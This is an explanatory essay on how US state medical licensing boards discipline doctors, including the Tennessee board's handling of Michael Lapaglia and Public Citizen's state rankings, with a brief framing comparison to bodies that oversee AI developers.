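# How professional licensing boards discipline their own members, and what their record implies for AI oversight bodies

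## How licensing boards discipline professionals, and who oversees AI developers

A licensing board is a state body that admits people to a profession, sets its practice rules and can restrict or remove a licence. In the United States, such boards regulate doctors, dentists, nurses, engineers, barbers and auctioneers, among others. Estimates of the share of American workers who need a licence range from about a fifth to nearly 30%. Most boards have a majority of practitioner members, who hold the licence that the board issues. The rest are public members, who come from outside the profession. So when a patient accuses a surgeon of dangerous work, other doctors usually decide whether the surgeon keeps operating.

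States let professionals discipline their peers because a surgeon, for example, can judge an operation better than a civil servant can. But the surgeon may also be slow to end a colleague's career. Governments face a similar choice with artificial intelligence, because many of the people best able to judge an advanced AI model work for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Licensing boards have relied on insiders for more than a century, and their records give some idea of how well that works.

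State legislatures create boards through statutes called practice acts, which outline the profession and leave most of the detail to the board. Boards decide whom to admit by checking degrees, examination results and references. They also write practice rules and discipline professionals. Allensworth (2017), in *Foxes at the Henhouse*, gives the example of a Texas rule that required doctors to meet patients in person before forming a doctor-patient relationship, which a telemedicine company challenged in court. Board members generally both write the rules and judge cases under them, while many government agencies separate these roles. Allensworth and Gallagher (2024), in *Doctors Playing Lawyers*, a comparison of medical discipline in the United States and Britain, argue that combining the roles keeps the rules vague, since members who will judge the cases themselves have little reason to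 limit their own discretion.

### Who holds the seats

Allensworth read the licensing statutes of all fifty states and found 1,790 boards, or about thirty-six per state. She counted only boards for occupations in which the law requires education, experience or an examination before a person can work, so she left out voluntary certificates, protected job titles and simple registration. The law requires 1,515 of these boards (85%) to have a majority of current licence holders.

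Some boards license several occupations, and their majority may combine members from more than one. California's veterinary board had four vets, one veterinary technician and three public members, so licence holders had a majority but vets alone did not. Excluding such boards lowers the figure to 1,239, or 69%. Every board in Tennessee and Michigan met the broader test, which counts all licence holders together. California had the lowest share, at 47%.

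These figures count seats whether or not anyone fills them. Allensworth also read the minutes of more than eighty boards and found that public members' seats were vacant, or the members absent, often enough to change who controlled the board. Connecticut's board for shorthand reporters left one public seat vacant for five years. By statute, licence holders do not have a majority of the six seats on New Jersey's court reporting board, yet they were the majority for every decision it made from 2014 until her study. On several occasions, the only members present were two licence holders. Some public members also lack a full vote. The public member of South Carolina's dental board, for example, could not vote on licensing examinations. The boards whose minutes Allensworth read are only about 5% of the total, and she does not claim to know how common such cases are elsewhere. Seat counts also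 don't show how practitioner members use their control once a complaint arrives.

### One complaint, from letter to court

Suppose a patient's sister writes to the state medical board that a doctor is selling opioid prescriptions for cash without examining patients. Her complaint would follow much the same route in any state, though the details vary. The best guide to the share of complaints that end at each stage is *State Discipline of Physicians* (2006), which Urban Institute researchers wrote for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), using case studies of six states and national data for 2003.

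Clerical staff log the complaint and check that the board has authority over it. About 14% of complaints end at this stage, including those about a doctor's charges or the lack of patient parking. No practitioner has to take part in this stage. The first practitioner to make a decision is usually a consulting professional (another doctor, if the complaint is about a doctor), who reads the allegation and gives an opinion on whether it describes improper practice.

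If the consultant thinks there is a case, investigators request patient charts, interview witnesses and subpoena documents. When they finish, doctors again decide whether to go further, either as a single consultant or as the majority of a panel. Almost two-thirds of all complaints close at the investigation stage, usually for lack of evidence.

A lawyer for the board carries out the panel's choice. The lawyer may send a private warning letter, which does not affect the licence, or a letter of formal charges. After formal charges, the two sides usually negotiate. Most often they reach a consent order, a sanction that the regulator's lawyers and the accused agree on instead of the board imposing one after a hearing. The board must approve the order, so practitioners decide here too, although Allensworth and Gallagher describe the approval as usually a rubber stamp.

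Both sides have reasons to settle. Officials in three of the six states told HHS that a recent, fully contested case about quality of care had cost $100,000. By settling, the accused doctor avoids a public trial and gains a say in how the order describes the facts. The board's lawyer has little leverage, because the alternative to a deal is a hearing before the doctor's own peers. But officials in several states said that settlements had become harder to reach because doctors feared that health plans would drop them over even a minor sanction.

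If the talks fail, the case goes to a contested hearing, which resembles a trial. In most states the board, or a panel of its members, finds the facts, decides whether the practitioner violated the practice act and picks the sanction. In some of those states an administrative law judge, an official who presides over agency hearings, rules on evidence, but the panel decides the case. In other states, the judge hears the whole case and proposes a decision, which the board can adopt or reject. Under either system, practitioners make the agency's final decision. At the time of the HHS study, about two-thirds of boards had to find only that misconduct was more likely than not, while the others required "clear and convincing" evidence.

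A doctor who loses before the board can appeal to a state court, where judges rather than practitioners decide the case. The judges defer to the board on the facts, and they may throw out a sanction as arbitrary but cannot impose a harsher one.

About 1.5% of complaints reached a hearing, and almost 5% ended in a sanction. Even if every hearing had produced a sanction, at least roughly two-thirds of sanctions must have come from negotiation. Putting different people on hearing panels would therefore directly affect the decisions in only a very small fraction of complaints. It might still change settlements by making accused doctors fear a hearing. The quiet closures during investigation would continue unless outsiders reviewed those as well.

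### The four sanctions

A board that finds misconduct can impose four main sanctions. A *reprimand* is a public rebuke that leaves the practitioner free to work without restriction. *Probation with conditions* lets the practitioner keep working, but the board may require a chaperone in the examining room, a monitor who reviews patient files, treatment for addiction, or an end to prescribing controlled drugs. *Suspension* stops the practitioner from working for a time. *Revocation* removes the licence, though in the United States the practitioner can often reapply.

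Boards can also impose fines and compulsory courses, and some practitioners surrender a licence rather than contest a case. In an emergency, most boards can suspend someone immediately and hold the hearing afterwards, which is called summary suspension. Comparisons between states often focus on serious disciplinary action, meaning a revocation, a suspension, a surrender under investigation or another order that clearly limits a person's ability to practise. The term excludes private letters of warning.

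Practice acts give board members little help in choosing a sanction. They usually require only that it serve the public's health, safety and welfare. Allensworth and Gallagher propose basing the choice on what the practitioner is likely to do next. A reprimand suits someone who is competent and ethical now. Probation suits someone who will be safe under certain conditions, and suspension suits someone who is unsafe today but may recover with training or treatment. Revocation is for people whom nobody can reasonably expect to trust again. On this view, a second chance makes sense when the misconduct had an identifiable, fixable cause, such as outdated knowledge. It makes little sense for a doctor who sold prescriptions or extorted sex from patients, and a third chance is almost never right.

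Board members also consider factors that this test leaves out. Some told HHS they worried that discipline would leave a rural area short of doctors or cut patients off from pain medication. Those harms are real, but the members had marginal cases in mind, and the argument against discipline gets much weaker as the misconduct gets worse.

### How a regulator comes to serve the regulated

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public's. A majority of practitioner members on a licensing board does not prove that the board is captured. Boards can become captured in several ways, and a remedy for one may not address another.

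The most personal influence on how boards discipline professionals is members' sympathy for their colleagues. Allensworth attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people for her book *The Licensing Racket*. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn’t Work* summarizes the book and quotes her as saying that members come "primed to see the humanity in their fallen colleagues". A doctor on a panel knows that her own practice is imperfect and can imagine facing discipline herself. She may be sincere and have nothing to gain from leniency.

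Self-interest does not always favour leniency. Practitioner members gain when their profession is hard to enter, because fewer competitors mean higher prices; Allensworth describes cosmetology boards that tried to bring African-style hair braiders under their own licence. Members also gain from low licence fees, which leave less money for investigations. But a profession's reputation suffers when a predator keeps his licence, so self-interest ought to make a board harsh on the worst offenders. Allensworth and Gallagher admit that leniency towards such people is harder to understand. They suggest that the urge to protect a colleague, or to treat the accused as one would wish to be treated, outweighs concern about reputation. If they are right, rules against financial conflicts of interest would do little to prevent this leniency.

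Governors usually appoint board members, often after consulting the profession's association, and most practitioner members come from the association's ranks. In some places, the governor must choose from a pool of candidates picked by the association. *Choosing the Gatekeepers* (Slivinski, 2022) found 96 instances of this across 23 states and 17 occupations. Slivinski wrote it for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against licensing restrictions, but anyone can check the count against state appointment laws. Because an association exists to advance its members, a board it has picked may lean towards the profession even when nobody on the panel has met the accused.

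Finally, a board may depend on the profession for essentials, chiefly money and information. Licence fees funded almost all the work of the six boards in the HHS study, and officials reported that doctors strongly resisted any increase. But legislatures decide how much of the fee money a board may spend, and before 2002 Massachusetts gave its medical board only about 40% of it. When the state raised fees that year, the medical society supported the increase on condition that the board receive all of it, and the board's resources doubled. So doctors sometimes support a stronger regulator, and a board may be underfunded because of legislators rather than the profession.

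Information is harder to get. The accused doctor holds the patient records, colleagues are the ones who see bad work, and a case about quality of care needs other doctors as expert witnesses. In the five states that gave figures, between 59% and 90% of complaints came from the public, and at most 10% came from hospitals. Patients cannot always recognise poor treatment. The customers of a doctor who sells opioid prescriptions have reason to keep quiet, which is why the complaint in the example came from a sister. A board with only public members would have the same problem.

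Allensworth and Gallagher know of one study that compared the membership of boards with their disciplinary rates. It did not find a strong effect from the share of public members, but better staffing and funding were associated with more discipline. They reply that doctors dominated every medical board at the time, so the study could not test what a board under outside control would do. This is a fair reply, but it also means that the American data do not directly support the claim that outsiders would be stricter.

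### Why leniency is hard to measure

Showing that a board is lenient requires knowing how much misconduct it should have punished, and nobody knows that. The number of sanctions per thousand doctors is the product of how many commit misconduct, what share of them are reported, and what share of those reports the board acts on. Only the last depends on how strict the board is.

In one hypothetical state, 20 of every 1,000 doctors commit serious misconduct, and the board receives reports about half of them and sanctions a fifth of those reported. In another, 4 of every 1,000 commit serious misconduct, and the board receives reports about all of them and sanctions half. Both boards sanction 2 doctors per 1,000, but the first takes no action against 80% of the doctors reported to it, compared with 50% for the second.

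Researchers therefore often measure how many complaints lead to action. Allensworth and Gallagher report that about 2% of complaints against physicians result in public discipline, but their figure comes from a single state. Their source is a November 2020 audit, the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Georgia Composite Medical Board*, which covers about 1,050 cases that the board closed in fiscal year 2020. Eighteen of those cases ended in a public order and 17% ended in a confidential letter of concern. The board closed 81% with neither.

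Georgia's figure is a poor basis for a national estimate. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors* (2026) ranked the state's board next to last among the states for serious disciplinary action. The HHS figure of almost 5% is national, but it is old and measures something slightly different. It covers every level of sanction and includes complaints that staff reject at intake, which the Georgia auditors left out. About 5% of complaints against lawyers end in any sanction. All three rates are probably in the low single digits.

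A rate that low does not by itself show that boards are lenient, because many complaints have no merit and states differ in what they log as a complaint. The six boards in the HHS study recorded between 29 and 126 complaints per thousand practising doctors. A board that logs every complaint it receives will show a lower rate of action than one that logs only serious ones, even if both treat the serious ones identically.

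Georgia's private letters are more informative, because a letter of concern means the board saw something worth raising, and it sent nearly ten of them for each public order. But the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts did not try to judge whether the board had decided its cases correctly, citing the complexity of the cases and a statute that made no sanction mandatory. Its auditors also found that the board kept no record of its reasons when it closed a case without action.

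Discipline rates among doctors whom someone else has already found wanting are stronger evidence that boards are lenient than the 2% figure. Allensworth and Gallagher cite work by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, which found that nationally, a doctor who had paid out on ten malpractice claims still had only a 33% chance of board discipline. Among doctors whose own hospitals had taken action against them, more than half faced no board sanction. Malpractice suits are an inexact guide to competence, as Allensworth and Gallagher point out, but ten payouts is a lot, and hospitals have a reputation for easing bad doctors out quietly instead of disciplining them.

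### The bodies that oversee AI developers

No American board licenses AI developers, so other kinds of organisation oversee them. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models. Its staff might, for example, try to get a model to help with a cyberattack, then tell the developer and the government what happened. It usually cannot punish anyone. A standards body has committees that write technical specifications, such as a procedure for testing a model for a particular risk. Companies can ignore these specifications until a law or a contract relies on them. A private AI auditor is a firm or non-profit that checks whether a developer's models, records or safety procedures meet a set of requirements and reports what it finds. Unless the law fixes the terms, the developer chooses and pays the auditor and decides how much it gets to see.

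## Tennessee's medical board and the doctors it kept in practice

Leniency is easier to recognise once a doctor has admitted misconduct, because only the sanction is left to decide. From 2018, Allensworth attended meetings of the Tennessee Board of Medical Examiners, nine of whose twelve members are doctors, to watch it make that decision. She and Gallagher later read five years of the board's orders.

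### The Lapaglia case

Allensworth took a particular interest in the extreme case of Michael Lapaglia, an emergency room doctor. Dana Chivvis, who reported on it in 2020 for This American Life's *Trust Me I'm a Doctor*, said it looked like "a perfect storm of regulatory failure".

Lapaglia first got into trouble in North Carolina, where the medical board charged him in 2002 with an inappropriate personal relationship with a hospitalised sixteen-year-old. The doctors supervising his training had made the allegation. Allensworth and Gallagher found that he ignored the board's requests for his side of the story and let his licence lapse. The board dismissed the case in 2005.

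By 2010 Lapaglia was working in a Tennessee emergency room. Police brought in Felix Booker in handcuffs, suspecting that he had hidden drugs in his rectum. Booker refused an examination, so Lapaglia had him sedated, then paralysed and intubated, and found a rock of crack cocaine. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the search was unconstitutional and shocked the conscience. Lapaglia testified that he had done rectal examinations on two other people for the police. A fourth man said he had submitted only after Lapaglia threatened to paralyse him. The state's Department of Health, which provides the board's staff and lawyers, received a report of the searches, but the board did not discipline Lapaglia and, because it took no action, published no reasons.

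In 2013, police answering a domestic disturbance call searched a doctor's house. They found 45 jars of marijuana, a digital scale, a ledger of names and amounts, a pistol, about a hundred prescription pills, and vials of fentanyl, morphine and an anaesthetic. His girlfriend said he had threatened to kill her with the drugs in the vials, and he told police she was delusional. He pleaded no contest to drug charges, which the court dismissed after a form of probation. The medical board settled its own case in March 2014 with a consent order that put his licence on probation. The order required treatment for his Valium addiction and made him give up his authority to prescribe controlled drugs, which depends on registration with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

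Few employers would now take Lapaglia. He worked at an addiction clinic where another doctor wrote his patients' prescriptions. In early 2018 he and a friend, Dr Charles Brooks, started a business called L&B Healthcare. Brooks was on probation too, for having sex with a patient, but he still had his DEA registration. L&B had no premises. Lapaglia sold prescriptions for $300 in cash from his home and at least once in a McDonald's car park. They were for drugs such as Valium and Suboxone, an opioid used to treat addiction. Brooks had signed some of the forms in advance, and when those ran out Lapaglia forged his signature. Both men said they were treating addicted patients. Lapaglia agreed to plead guilty to two federal charges in October 2018, according to the Knoxville television station WBIR. The board suspended his licence in January 2019.

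Board members then considered the scheme three times in five months. In March a panel heard the case against Brooks, with Lapaglia as a witness. The Department of Health's lawyer, Andrew Coffman, asked the panel to revoke Brooks's license, but it refused because it thought revocation too harsh. Coffman therefore offered Lapaglia a mild deal: a return to practice within about a month, five years' probation, monitoring by a doctors' addiction group and a two-year ban on prescribing controlled drugs. In May the full board unanimously rejected the deal as too light. One doctor said he could not approve it in good conscience. The public members were angrier, and one of them, Julianne Cole, called Lapaglia "not safe to be out in the public".

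His contested hearing took place in July, before Cole and two doctors, Phyllis Miller and Stephen Loyd. It was Loyd's second day on the board. He had received a two-hour orientation, but nobody had given him a copy of the statutes and rules he was about to apply.

Coffman opened by saying that the two sides agreed on most of the facts. He described the earlier drug charges as relating to Lapaglia's personal use, listed the available sanctions and recommended none of them. When Lapaglia claimed nobody had ever accused him of drug trafficking, Coffman did not challenge him. The panel had copies of the state and federal criminal judgments, but Allensworth, who was in the room, saw no sign that the members read them.

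Loyd, an addiction doctor who has recovered from a pill addiction, led the deliberations. He had questioned Lapaglia for several minutes about how to treat dependence, but asked only two questions about the L&B scheme. He told the panel that he hoped he was a decent judge of somebody's heart, and that he saw a man who cared about his patients. Tennessee law makes panels deliberate in public, so Lapaglia was listening. When the members discussed requiring him to get certified in addiction medicine, he asked them not to.

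The panel gave the doctor back his licence, with five years' probation, monitoring and a few courses. It did not bar him from prescribing controlled drugs if the DEA registered him again. Two months earlier, the board had rejected a harsher deal as too light. By 2020 he was making house calls for $50 in cash. In May 2021 a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, although the guidelines suggested six to twelve. Oak Ridge Today's *Former ER doc sentenced to 18 months for drug conspiracy* reports that the prosecutor said even 18 months might be considered too lenient.

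### What the panel never saw

The panel heard nothing about the North Carolina charges, the forced searches, the girlfriend's restraining order or most of what police had found in the house. All of this was public, because North Carolina's board puts its disciplinary records online and the appeals court had published its opinion. After the hearing, Loyd searched for Lapaglia's name on his phone and found an article about the domestic violence.

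Coffman told This American Life that he left this history out because the rules of evidence would have excluded the searches and the details of the earlier drug charges, and because the hearing was about the fraudulent prescriptions, not everything Lapaglia had ever done. Those are good reasons when a panel is deciding whether a doctor did what he is accused of, but poor ones when it is choosing a sanction, which depends on what he is likely to do next.

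Criminal courts avoid the problem by holding a separate sentencing hearing, where the judge can consider the defendant's past. Allensworth says Tennessee law already allows the medical board to split its hearings in the same way. Lapaglia admitted the basic facts, so the first half of a split hearing could have been very short.

### Five years of decisions

Allensworth and Gallagher reviewed the board's public discipline from 2016 to 2020 to find out how typical such leniency was. They took doctors' names from the Department of Health's disciplinary reports and looked up the orders in the state's licence database. They sorted 264 cases by allegation: criminal conviction, personal misuse of drugs or alcohol, malpractice, fraud, improper prescribing and sexual misconduct. A case could fall into more than one category, as when a doctor traded prescriptions for sex. They classed sanctions that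 stopped the doctor from practising (suspension, revocation, surrender and retirement) as severe, and fines, courses, reprimands and probation as modest.

By this measure, 56% of the cases ended in a severe sanction, rising to 63% for fraud and 67% for sexual misconduct. The board revoked the licence in only 33% of sexual misconduct cases, but about half of the remaining doctors were suspended, gave up their licences or retired. The numbers are small, with 50 sexual misconduct cases across Tennessee and the United Kingdom, the comparison country.

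Even when the board revoked a doctor's licence, the revocation could be brief. The board learned in 2013 that an obstetrician had apparently traded drugs for sex with eleven patients. It revoked his licence in 2017 and reinstated him in 2018, on condition that a chaperone be present whenever he saw a patient.

The prescribing figures are better evidence of leniency. In 79 cases the board found that a doctor had supplied controlled drugs outside professional practice, in bad faith or in unjustifiable amounts. It kept 52 of those doctors (66%) in practice with a reprimand or probation, and many could still prescribe. Allensworth and Gallagher note that the board's wording closely matches the federal law that makes such prescribing a felony. A criminal conviction also requires proof that the doctor knew the prescribing was unauthorised, and some of the 52 may have been careless and not known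 this. But it is hard to see why a doctor found to have prescribed this way should be allowed to keep prescribing the same drugs.

Tennessee does not seem unusual. The National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of discipline and malpractice payments, classed 32% of the board's penalties in 2019 and 2020 as severe, against 39% nationally. With only 69 Tennessee penalties in the count, that gap could easily be chance. Allensworth and Gallagher's own figure for Tennessee was 56%, and the much larger gap between that and the Data Bank's 32% shows how much such percentages depend on the years chosen and how penalties are coded. They trust their own figures more because they worked directly from the orders.

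### Why the sanctions were light

Allensworth and Gallagher blame the way the system is designed. Their explanation has several parts, and the Lapaglia case supports some better than others.

Board members are part-time volunteers with little training. Loyd told Chivvis that he did not know whether he was in a real court or whether he was supposed to act like a juror. But inexperience alone does not make people lenient, since the public members who wanted Lapaglia off the streets in May were volunteers too. Training might still have taught Loyd to notice when a defendant was winning him over.

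The lack of clear standards did more obvious damage. The board's policy on sexual misconduct defines the offence at some length, but then just lets the board impose whatever discipline it deems necessary. Its members also had no settled view of what forging prescriptions deserved. They told Coffman in March that he was asking for too much and in May that he was asking for too little, so in July he asked for nothing. Vague rules make decisions inconsistent, but they leave a panel as free to be harsh as to be lenient, so something else must be pushing the decisions towards leniency.

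Money explains less in this case than in others. Small budgets can slow investigations, and the board took three years to act against a doctor whose prescribing probably led to five overdose deaths in one year. But Lapaglia had confessed, and finding the missing records cost nothing. Boards also pass up cheap information. The Practice's *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an excerpt from Allensworth's book, reports that only three boards pay the Data Bank an extra $2 per licensee for automatic alerts about new discipline and malpractice payments. Alerts for Tennessee's roughly 17,000 doctors would cost about $34,000.

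Boards are also under pressure to settle, both because hearings are expensive and because they can be long. One hearing in Tennessee took seventeen months to get from opening arguments to deliberations, and volunteers would rather approve a deal than sit through that. Allensworth and Gallagher want to replace all negotiated settlements with public hearings. Lapaglia's case complicates that proposal, because the settlement was stricter than the outcome of the hearing that replaced it. Coffman had made a lenient offer because a panel had just refused to revoke Brooks's license. Abolishing settlements would therefore do little good unless the hearings changed as well.

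The last reason is that boards treat misconduct as illness or ignorance. In 1980 the American Medical Association proposed that doctors misbehave because they are "dated", "disabled" by addiction, "duped" by patients or "dishonest". Of these, only dishonesty cannot be fixed with a course or treatment. Allensworth and Gallagher say boards still think in these terms. When a nurse prescribed one patient 51 pills a day, Tennessee's separate nursing board fined her and put her on probation with extra education, but left her free to prescribe. After the Department of Health challenged that order, a new panel permanently barred her from prescribing controlled drugs.

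In the same data, personal misuse of drugs or alcohol was the one category in which Tennessee's medical board imposed severe sanctions more often than the British tribunal did, although the board had only eight such cases. So the board was not especially lenient toward addiction itself. The problem arises when members use addiction to excuse something else. Lapaglia testified that he had been sober for years when he wrote the forged prescriptions, so his old addiction could not explain them, but Loyd still saw him as a recovering addict.

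### The case for judgement by peers

Defenders of self-regulation argue that only people who practise medicine can judge it. *Out of Bounds*, an article on how medical boards handle opioid cases, explains that patients differ and a condition may have several reasonable treatments. A board therefore must apply the standard of care case by case, and may need people who know how doctors currently practise. A layperson can see that a dose is high, but may not know enough to say whether it was reckless for a patient who had been on opioids for years.

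Outsiders who misjudge doctors' prescribing can hurt patients. *Cops Practicing Medicine*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that police have no medical expertise and should refer suspected bad prescribing to licensing boards. *The DEA's War on Addiction Doctors*, a 2023 opinion piece on KevinMD, describes how Tom Reach, an addiction doctor, lost his licence under a newer Tennessee law without the medical board deciding whether he was fit to practise. It argues that raids on addiction doctors make others afraid to prescribe buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction and saves lives. The piece is one-sided, but the fear it describes is plausible, and a board that revoked licences too readily could cause the same fear.

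At the May meeting, the board's public members were the ones most alarmed about Lapaglia. That makes it hard to accept the AMA ethics council's broader claim that nobody but doctors can reasonably be expected to speak up for patients conscientiously.

Allensworth and Gallagher reply that a panel can have medical expertise without a majority of doctors. They propose one doctor, one lawyer and one layperson, with expert witnesses for technical cases. They argue that most cases are not technical, because nobody needs a medical degree to judge a doctor who sells prescriptions. This is convincing for the cases that reach a hearing. But consulting doctors screen complaints long before that, and expertise could matter more at that stage than on the panel, because the complaints they close may often involve difficult questions about treatment.

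In the L&B hearings, the most useful questions needed no medical knowledge. Charles Handorf, a doctor on the panel that heard Brooks's case, asked whether the clinic had a business licence or had ever filed a tax return. It had no licence and had never filed a return, and he said it didn't sound like a business at all. Loyd used his medical expertise to agree with Lapaglia that patients taken off Valium-type drugs too quickly will relapse, which may be true but had nothing to do with the forged signatures.

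The other main defence is that rehabilitation works and keeps scarce doctors in practice. There is evidence that it works. Allensworth and Gallagher themselves cite research that describes addiction in doctors as generally treatable, and a study of a monitoring programme that found most doctors with mental health problems could safely keep working under supervision. A licence is also legally a form of property, so a board needs good grounds to take it away.

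The obvious worry about keeping disciplined doctors in practice is that they will reoffend. In a national study published in 2007, Darren Grant and Kelly Alfred found that doctors who returned to practice after a moderate or severe sanction were more than twenty times as likely to face discipline again as doctors with clean records were to face it for the first time. Most of the sanctioned doctors may still have avoided further discipline. If boards disciplined 1 in 500 doctors with clean records, twenty times that rate would be 1 in 25. Boards also watch sanctioned doctors more closely, and doctors on probation have extra conditions to break. Reoffending has been measured more directly among lawyers, where 48% of those who kept their licences after a first disciplinary action reoffended. These findings justify close monitoring and few second chances, but they do not show that every disciplined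 doctor should lose his licence.

The scarcity argument is partly right. Lapaglia's lawyer told the July panel that his client was trapped because insurers would not accept him and "no employer will touch him". The Practice reports that such doctors go to prisons, short-staffed public hospitals and solo practices that take cash. One in five doctors in Georgia's public prisons has serious discipline on record, about eight times the rate for all doctors in the state. So lenient boards probably help fill jobs that other doctors don't want. But patients in these places have little choice of doctor, and no hospital committee or insurer checks the work of a solo practice that takes cash. Loyd came to see this as the worst part of his decision, because he had sent Lapaglia back to the kind of vulnerable patients Loyd himself treats.

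### Whether different members would have decided differently

Loyd later told Chivvis that if he had read the bare facts of the drug charges and the borrowed DEA number on paper, with no Lapaglia in the room, he would have revoked the licence. He had those facts in July, so missing information cannot explain the difference. He also said he had sympathised with a doctor who reminded him of himself. He was speaking with hindsight, but the vote in May supports him, because a board with nine doctors on it had reviewed a written deal for the same offence and unanimously wanted something tougher.

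His second point was about the forced searches, which he called unforgivable. He learned of them from Allensworth a few weeks after the hearing. The panel had not heard about them because of the evidence rules, the single-stage hearing and Coffman's narrow view of what the case was about, and a panel of laypeople would not have heard about them either.

The members themselves were at fault for not reading the criminal judgments, which they had in front of them. Cole shares the blame with the doctors. She had called Lapaglia unsafe in May, and in July she sat on the panel that restored his licence. The two doctors could have outvoted her, but This American Life mentions no dissent.

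Blame for the 52 prescribers who stayed in practice is harder to divide. The board had already found against them, so it had evidence of what they had done. But the cases in the study include consent orders, which show what the members would tolerate and may be more lenient than what they would have chosen. Allensworth and Gallagher had to look to Britain for a system in which outsiders decide. Doctors there are usually a minority on the tribunals that judge them.

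## Georgia's medical board and discipline rates across the states

Tennessee's sanctions look light, but one board's record is not enough to judge how strict a board could reasonably be. Public Citizen ranks state medical boards by how often they seriously restrict doctors, most recently for 2023 to 2025. Teegardin (2026), in *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation*, reports that Georgia averaged 13.3 serious disciplinary actions a year and that only Indiana ranked lower. Alaska, Ohio and Alabama had the highest rates. Georgia has ranked 50th among the fifty states and the District of Columbia in every three-year average since 2019.

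Georgia licenses about 55,000 physicians, so 13.3 actions a year is roughly 0.24 per 1,000 physicians, or one for every 4,100. Public Citizen's previous edition used a lower count of Georgia's doctors, 41,659 in 2022, which would put the rate at 0.32. Georgia would need about 80 serious actions a year, six times its current number, to match Alaska's rate. Alaska's board oversees far fewer doctors and could reach that rate with around ten.

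### How Public Citizen counts

The previous edition, *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023* (Oshel and Steinbrook, 2024), explains the method in detail. Oshel and Steinbrook started from the actions that boards had reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank, where Oshel used to be a research director. They counted refusals to renew a licence as serious actions, but not probation, even with conditions attached, because they consider most conditions unenforceable. Under these rules, Tennessee's suspension of Lapaglia in January 2019 would count, but the probation that replaced it in July would not.

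Oshel and Steinbrook ranked the 54 boards with at least 5,000 licensees. For each board, they averaged three years of disciplinary actions and divided by the number of doctors it licensed. There are more boards than states because some states have a separate board for osteopaths, who hold a D.O. degree instead of an M.D.

Nationally, boards took 0.81 serious actions per 1,000 doctors a year in 2021–2023, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021. Among ranked boards, Ohio had the highest rate, 1.82, almost eleven times Indiana's 0.17, the lowest. Total actions fell from 1,489 in 2017 to 1,196 in 2023. Oshel and Steinbrook could not rule out an effect from the COVID-19 pandemic, but boards took fewer actions in 2023 than in 2020.

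| Board | Doctors licensed, 2022 | Serious actions a year, 2021–2023 | Rate per 1,000, 2019–2021 | Rate per 1,000, 2021–2023 | Rank, 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 53,110 | 96.7 | 1.61 | 1.82 | 1 |
| Wisconsin | 32,165 | 48.0 | 1.23 | 1.49 | 3 |
| Alabama | 20,591 | 27.7 | 1.07 | 1.34 | 6 |
| Washington (M.D.) | 29,855 | 35.3 | 1.04 | 1.18 | 9 |
| Alaska | 5,540 | 5.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 15 |
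| Tennessee (M.D.) | 25,562 | 19.7 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 22 |
| Pennsylvania (M.D.) | 55,824 | 14.3 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 52 |
| Georgia | 41,659 | 10.0 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 53 |
| Indiana | 32,017 | 5.3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 54 |

Georgia's board has become somewhat more active since then. It took 7 serious actions in 2023 and averaged 13.3 a year over 2023–2025, which implies about 33 in 2024 and 2025 combined. The increase did not change its rank.

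### Whether doctors misbehave equally everywhere

Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to believe that doctors in one state are more likely to be incompetent or dishonest than those in another, so they attribute all the differences in discipline rates to the boards. Taken literally, this is too strong, because states differ in the ages and specialties of their doctors, and probably in how many run the sort of cash prescribing business that Lapaglia did. But such differences matter here only if they could be large enough to explain the ranking.

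Some of the movement among small boards is due to chance. Alaska took 15 serious actions in 2021–2023, and a count that small can easily be four higher or lower by luck. Four fewer would have dropped Alaska from 15th to 28th, and four more would have raised it to 10th. Its first place in the new ranking is therefore weak evidence that its board is the strictest, although Public Citizen (2010) also ranked it first. The rates at the bottom of the table are too low to be due to luck. At the national rate, Indiana would have taken about 78 serious actions in those three years, but it took 16. Georgia would have taken about 100, but it took 30.

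Another problem is that the rates are per licence, and a doctor can hold licences in several states. A board with many licensees who practise elsewhere will look more lenient than it is. This could matter in Georgia, where the published number of licensed physicians has grown by about a third since 2022. But even if a third of the 55,000 never saw a patient in Georgia, excluding them would raise the state's rate only to 0.36, less than half the 2021–2023 national figure.

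Changes within a state are a better test of the assumption, because a state's doctors do not change much in a few years. Wisconsin's board took 14 serious actions in 2018 and 51 in 2022. Misconduct is unlikely to have more than tripled in that time. In the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Wisconsin receives top 10 ranking for protecting patients*, the board's chair, Sheldon Wasserman, credited the increase to members appointed under Governor Tony Evers, who he said were strongly committed to protecting the public. Wasserman had an obvious interest in praising his own board.

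In Pennsylvania, by contrast, the number of serious actions reported by the M.D. board fell from 84 in 2017 to 30 in 2021 and none in 2023. Better conduct by doctors can't fully explain a drop to zero. The state's osteopathic board also reported none in 2023, which suggests a shared problem, perhaps a failure to report actions rather than a failure to take them. Late reports are common enough to affect the counts. After Public Citizen's earlier edition, New York's count for 2021 rose by 26 and Wisconsin's by 19. The ranking is based on what boards report to the Data Bank, so a board that fails to report its actions will appear lax even if it disciplines doctors.

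Oshel and Steinbrook also give newer figures that do not depend on comparing states. Of 17,054 doctors whose own hospitals had acted against them, 48% had never faced any action by a licensing board. Among the 933 whom their peers had judged an immediate threat to health or safety, 46% had never faced board action. It is hard to see how hospital politics, or boards reasonably reaching a different conclusion after investigating, could account for almost half of the doctors in this second group, though they may account for some.

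The assumption that doctors commit misconduct at the same rate in every state is not exactly true. It is accurate enough to show that Georgia and Indiana are unusually lenient, but not to show whether the board ranked 20th is stricter than the one ranked 30th. A middling rank also doesn't mean that a board is doing well. Tennessee's board ranked 22nd, close to the national rate, but it let two-thirds of the doctors in its improper prescribing cases keep practicing. Oshel and Steinbrook say there is no evidence that even 2.29 actions per 1,000 doctors, Kentucky's rate in 2017–2019, is enough to protect patients.

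### Doctors are the majority at both ends

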